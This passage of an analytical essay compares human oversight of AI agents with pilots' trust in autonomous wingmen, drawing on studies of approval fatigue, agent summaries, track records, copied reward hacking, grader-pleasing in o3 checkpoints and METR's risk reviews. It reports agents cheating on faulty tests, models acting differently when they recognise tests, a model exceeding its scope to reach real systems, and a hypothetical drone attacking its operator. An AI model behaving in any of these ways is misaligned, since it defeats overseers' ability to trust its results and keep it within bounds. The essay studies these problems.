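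Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues studied takeovers partway through a task in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). Twenty people completed 400 tasks on websites with an agent that they could pause or override at any time. They stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck or went against a preference, sometimes one they had not mentioned. Some took control briefly and gave it back, while others stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves.

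These handovers were easy because people chose when to take over and had little to catch up on. The tasks averaged seven to nine steps and took less than two minutes. Neither study compared voluntary handovers with the forced kind that reduced understanding among the Army aviators, and neither measured how long a person needs to take over an agent's work after hours away from it. *Handoff Debt* (2026) counts the extra work that a second agent has to do when it takes over an unfinished programming task without enough information. Researchers could measure something similar in people by timing how long they take to make their first correct change.

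### Can a summary replace watching?

Someone who returns to an agent's task usually has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed websites to answer questions and recorded its steps, with screenshots.

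One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart showed the process most prominently, and could make a sensible plan look convincing even when the agent had carried out one step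 badly.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions. When people spotted a wrong answer, it took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary record. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the display and 73% with the ordinary record, but that difference is too small to mean much in a study of 12 people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

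One reason may be that the summary repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display marked that requirement as met. A summary made from the agent's own record can help a person see where the task stands, but it can't confirm that the work is right. Someone taking over the aquarium task needs to know that the child's price is an estimate, and she needs a link to the page where she can check it.

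These results suggest that a clear summary can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In the two comparisons of summaries, people only judged a finished answer, so the results don't show how well a summary prepares someone to take over in the middle of a long task.

### One important approval in a hundred

Suppose an agent asks a programmer for 100 approvals in one long session each day. Ninety-nine are harmless, and one would permanently delete customer records. If she behaves like Anthropic's testers, she has a 17% chance of refusing the deletion when it is among the first 50 requests and a 5% chance when it comes later. If the deletion is equally likely to come at any point, she stops it on 11% of days.

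The agent could instead ask only before irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending a message or spending money. Software then has to identify those actions. Yan tested an AI model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences. When he simulated a ban on one type of action, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. At those error rates, the agent would ask the programmer about roughly four harmless actions a day, and it would ask her about the deletion 86% of the time.

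| When the agent asks | Requests a day | Deletion reaches her | She refuses it if she sees it | Deletion stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 100 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Irreversible actions only, with the attention of an early request | About 5 | 86% | 17% | 15% |
| Irreversible actions only, with closer attention | About 5 | 86% | 60% | 52% |

The 60% in the last row is roughly the share of unrequested actions that people blocked in Yan's study when they were asked to approve each of the 18 actions. Asking less often therefore helps a lot only if the programmer reads the remaining requests more carefully. She has good reason to, because about 18% of them now matter, up from 1%.

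Yan's results suggest people may not respond this way. In another group, an automated monitor handled the routine actions, so participants saw only ten requests, seven of them for things they had not asked the agent to do. They approved 46% of these unrequested actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who saw all 18 requests. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 requests on average. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, perhaps because they assumed their rules had already dealt with the dangerous ones.

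These comparisons are limited because the day was simulated and some of the unrequested actions were helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so we can't infer from the study how much a programmer would gain by going from 100 requests to five. But the study shows that designers can't assume people will read requests carefully just because there are few of them.

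Asking only about irreversible actions also works only if the important action is irreversible and the software recognises that it is. If the agent adds a line of code that exposes customers' card numbers, the programmer can undo the change, so the agent won't ask. But undoing it prevents theft only if she finds it before anyone steals the numbers, and Dissanayake's participants fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in their agents' code. If each approval takes ten seconds, 95 fewer requests a day would save her about 16 minutes, which she could spend testing the finished code.

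## Where does the comparison between wingmen and AI agents fail?

A lead pilot and a programmer who oversees AI agents make similar mistakes, but their machines differ in ways that affect how much each person can rely on a good track record. An agent can attempt almost any task on a computer, and its developers replace the model behind it every few months. Many copies may work side by side and read each other's output. An agent may also behave well mainly because it expects someone to grade it.

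### How long a track record lasts

Test pilots gradually find the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads at which it can fly safely. Testers have trouble finding the limits of the strongest AI agents. For a June 2026 evaluation, METR, a group that assesses the abilities and risks of frontier models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks.

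An agent can also stray from its task in ways that testers did not plan for. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, it is much harder to draw a boundary around everything an agent might do online than to draw a wingman's assigned airspace on a map and see when the aircraft leaves it.

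METR published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, twelve weeks after its evaluation of the previous version, Mythos 5. Suppose a company gives an agent ten important tasks a week. Even if all 120 tasks in twelve weeks succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The company would need more than three years to collect as many results as the 1,670 automatic recoveries in Auto GCAS's final tests. If a new version arrived every twelve weeks, the model would have been replaced about a dozen times by then.

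An AI developer can collect results much faster, because its customers may run more tasks in a day than an air force flies sorties in a decade. However, nobody checks most of those results carefully, and a good record at fixing web pages is weak evidence that an agent will handle payroll well. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and based some of its confidence on the model's few weeks of public use without a major incident, though so short a period can rule out only frequent disasters, not rare ones.

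Old records still have some value, since a new model usually resembles the last one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that the company's current ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned, that is, to pursue aims their developers did not intend. It lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The problem may be getting worse. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

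So an overseer has to check which version of an AI agent a track record comes from and what kind of task it covers. A lead pilot should check the same things after a wingman's software update, but less often and for a narrower job.

### One failure among several copies

People in the pull-down experiments were wrong to distrust good machines because one was faulty, but the same reaction can be correct when the agents are copies of one AI model.

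Suppose a pilot has four wingmen, and each has a 5% chance of a damaged radar. A wingman with a sound radar mislabels 1% of contacts, and one with a damaged radar mislabels 50%. Before the pilot has seen any errors, the chance that a given label is wrong is

0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345

or about 3.5%. Then one wingman mislabels a contact. The chance that its radar is damaged rises from 5% to 72% (0.025 / 0.0345), and the chance that its next label is wrong rises to about 37%. If damage to one radar has nothing to do with damage to another, the pilot has learned nothing about the other three wingmen.

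Now suppose a programmer runs four copies of an agent with the same error rates, but the 5% is the chance of a fault in the model they all share. One copy's error is then evidence that all four have the fault.

| | Chance of an error, before | Next output of the one that erred | Next output of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingmen with separate radar damage | 3.5% | 37% | 3.5% |
| Copies of one model | 3.5% | 37% | 37% |

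The pilot wastes most of her checks if she spreads them over all four wingmen, but the programmer will miss errors she had good reason to expect if she keeps trusting the other three copies as before.

Shared faults also make agreement among the copies less reassuring. The chance that all four wingmen mislabel the same contact is about one in 700,000, but the chance that all four copies do is about one in 320, because a single fault can mislead them all. Asking three more copies to check the first one's work is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it looks.

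Copies of an AI model differ only in the information and tools they have, while aircraft also differ in wear, damage and maintenance. After one copy makes an unexplained error, it is therefore reasonable to suspect the others until someone finds the cause. Few real cases are clear-cut, though. Two wingmen may share a fault because they run the same autopilot, and an agent may fail because of a misleading file that only it has read.

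### Cheating that spreads

Copies of a model can also pass on bad behaviour through their shared work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for specific test inputs. An agent could be honest, by submitting correct code and failing or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

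Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw in this record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents may have taken the record partly as permission to cheat and partly as a demonstration of how to do it. The permission explanation fits the finding that agents copied an accepted cheat more often than an identical rejected one. But even a rejected cheat contained code that passed the test, which honest agents could not produce.

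Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when nobody had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could arise because certain problems were easier to cheat on, giving neighbours the same reason to cheat. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

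The results are limited because all the tasks were programming problems that nobody could solve honestly, unlike most legitimate work, and because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, against 32% of those that had not, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

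An overseer may not be able to predict how an agent will behave in a team from its record when working alone. A wingman's damaged radar, by contrast, can send false data to the other wingmen, but it doesn't damage their radars.

### Good behaviour for a grader

An aircraft's radar labels a contact the same way whether or not an instructor is watching. An AI agent may be less consistent, because its training rewards it for satisfying a grader, the automated process that scores its answers. One agent could learn to do what its developers want, while another learns to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two agents behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

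*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

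Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
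| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions sided with the grader, and the later one did so far more. Setting the grader against the leaders matters because a model told only that the grader likes honesty might infer that its developers like it too. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party.

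The study does not show that the o3 model OpenAI released behaves this way, because the tested versions had no safety training. It covers mainly coding tasks, and the invented documents could have influenced the models in ways the researchers missed. Højmark and colleagues predict that the problem will grow as companies do more of this kind of training.

Even the possibility of such a model makes good behaviour weaker evidence. The general rule for updating on a record is

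odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if the machine is sound / chance of the record if it is not)

Suppose a wingman's identification software is either sound, labeling 99% of contacts correctly, or faulty, labeling 50% correctly, and a pilot thinks the two are equally likely. Ten correct labels in a row are about 930 times as likely from sound software, so after seeing them she can be nearly certain that the software is sound. But an AI agent whose goal is to please its grader might pass 99% of graded tasks, and so might an agent that shares its developers' goals. Since both would be equally likely to pass, no number of passes would change the odds of which kind of agent was being tested.

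Good results still show that an agent is competent and will probably behave well under similar grading. They are weaker evidence of what it will do when no one is grading, or when the grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good. A user who stops requiring her approval for an agent's actions after months of good behaviour removes one of the conditions under which she observed that behaviour.

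Testers could look for cases where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want, but a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. They therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of using the prompt to state what the grader rewards. METR's March 2026 summary of its Opus 4.6 review raised a similar concern, that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the results of alignment tests.

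### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The events in a well-known story about an Air Force drone attacking its operator to earn a reward never happened, even in a simulator.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference, according to The War Zone. Willison (2023) preserves the society's original summary of a "simulated test" in which a drone had to destroy missile sites and a human made the final decision on each attack. In that account, the drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the next part, in which trainers take points away for killing the operator and the drone destroys the communication tower instead.

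After the story spread, Hamilton said he had misspoken. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had run no such simulation and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment", as Losey and Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves.

It does show how a badly chosen reward can go wrong. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for attacking each of ten sites, the operator forbids three of the attacks, and the drone loses 50 points if it kills her.

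| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but destroying the tower is still the best one. A penalty for destroying the tower would help only until the drone found another way to avoid refusals. However, destroying the tower helps the drone only if its weapon can fire without a signal from the operator. The US rule against choosing new targets after losing the link protects the operator only if the software can't override it.

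AI agents have since been involved in real incidents with a similar cause, though none resembles the drone's attack on its operator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the British test and three other incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Unlike Hamilton's story, these incidents are evidence that a model can pursue a goal past the limits its overseers intended.

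### Who judges whether to trust the machine?

Air forces select their pilots, train them for years and have them fly next to the wingman. If the wingman flies too close, the lead pilot may die. Most people who use AI agents have had little training in overseeing them, and when an agent leaks customers' card numbers, the customers suffer most.

Training and personal risk do not prevent overtrust, so this difference is smaller than it seems. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator were professionals, and Patriot crews had strong reasons to avoid killing their allies. But trained operators give engineers informed complaints, as F-16 pilots did with Auto GCAS. A typical user of an AI agent can't tell its developers much about why it failed, and can't see how they trained it or whether it behaves differently in tests.

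So institutions have to do much of the judging for her. Pilots depend on institutions too, since engineers and test pilots approve an aircraft before a squadron gets it. The institutions that assess AI agents are newer, and their methods are less settled. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial exercise in assessing the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

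Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in its August report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

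Pilots trusted Auto GCAS for its performance, process and purpose, but METR's judgment rests mainly on what the models can't yet do. An air force might accept an unreliable drone because the drone carries no missiles, but it would have to reconsider once it armed the drone. AI models gain new abilities every few months, so METR's judgment could go out of date as quickly.

The reviewers also had limited information, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in it that were missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, METR reviewed another part of the same document with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's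 Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't do this job because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed such ties. Its willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate suggests that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes, but Gyges is right that it lacks the powers of an official regulator. Even an independent inspector with full powers would need a reliable test, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

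A programmer's trust in a model can therefore be calibrated to everything she has seen and still be misplaced if the developer and its reviewers have misjudged the model. Training her to check code more carefully would help her catch ordinary defects but would not help correct their misjudgment.

### Could wingmen develop the same problems?

These differences may shrink, because wingmen increasingly run software that learned its behaviour. If engineers update DARPA's agents on CCAs as often as they did on the X-62A, a pilot's experience with them could go out of date faster than a programmer's experience with an AI model. If the Air Force loads one version of an agent onto hundreds of aircraft, a fault in it will affect them all. A lead pilot who sees one wingman make an unexplained tactical error would then have reason to worry about the rest.

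Falco's head-on attacks showed how learned software adopts whatever behaviour its reward favours. This is a simpler problem than the one Højmark and colleagues studied, because Falco could learn which manoeuvres scored well without any concept of a grader. Software that only flies an aircraft is also easier to contain, because engineers can put separate limits on its speed, position and weapons.

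The comparison would be much closer if an air force used a general-purpose AI model for mission autonomy. Such a model might tell a test from a real mission, and combat trials contain many clues. The targets may exist only as data, a safety pilot may be aboard, and the flight takes place over a familiar range. The air force would need to find out whether the wingman behaves the same way without those clues, which is hard to do safely with live missiles.
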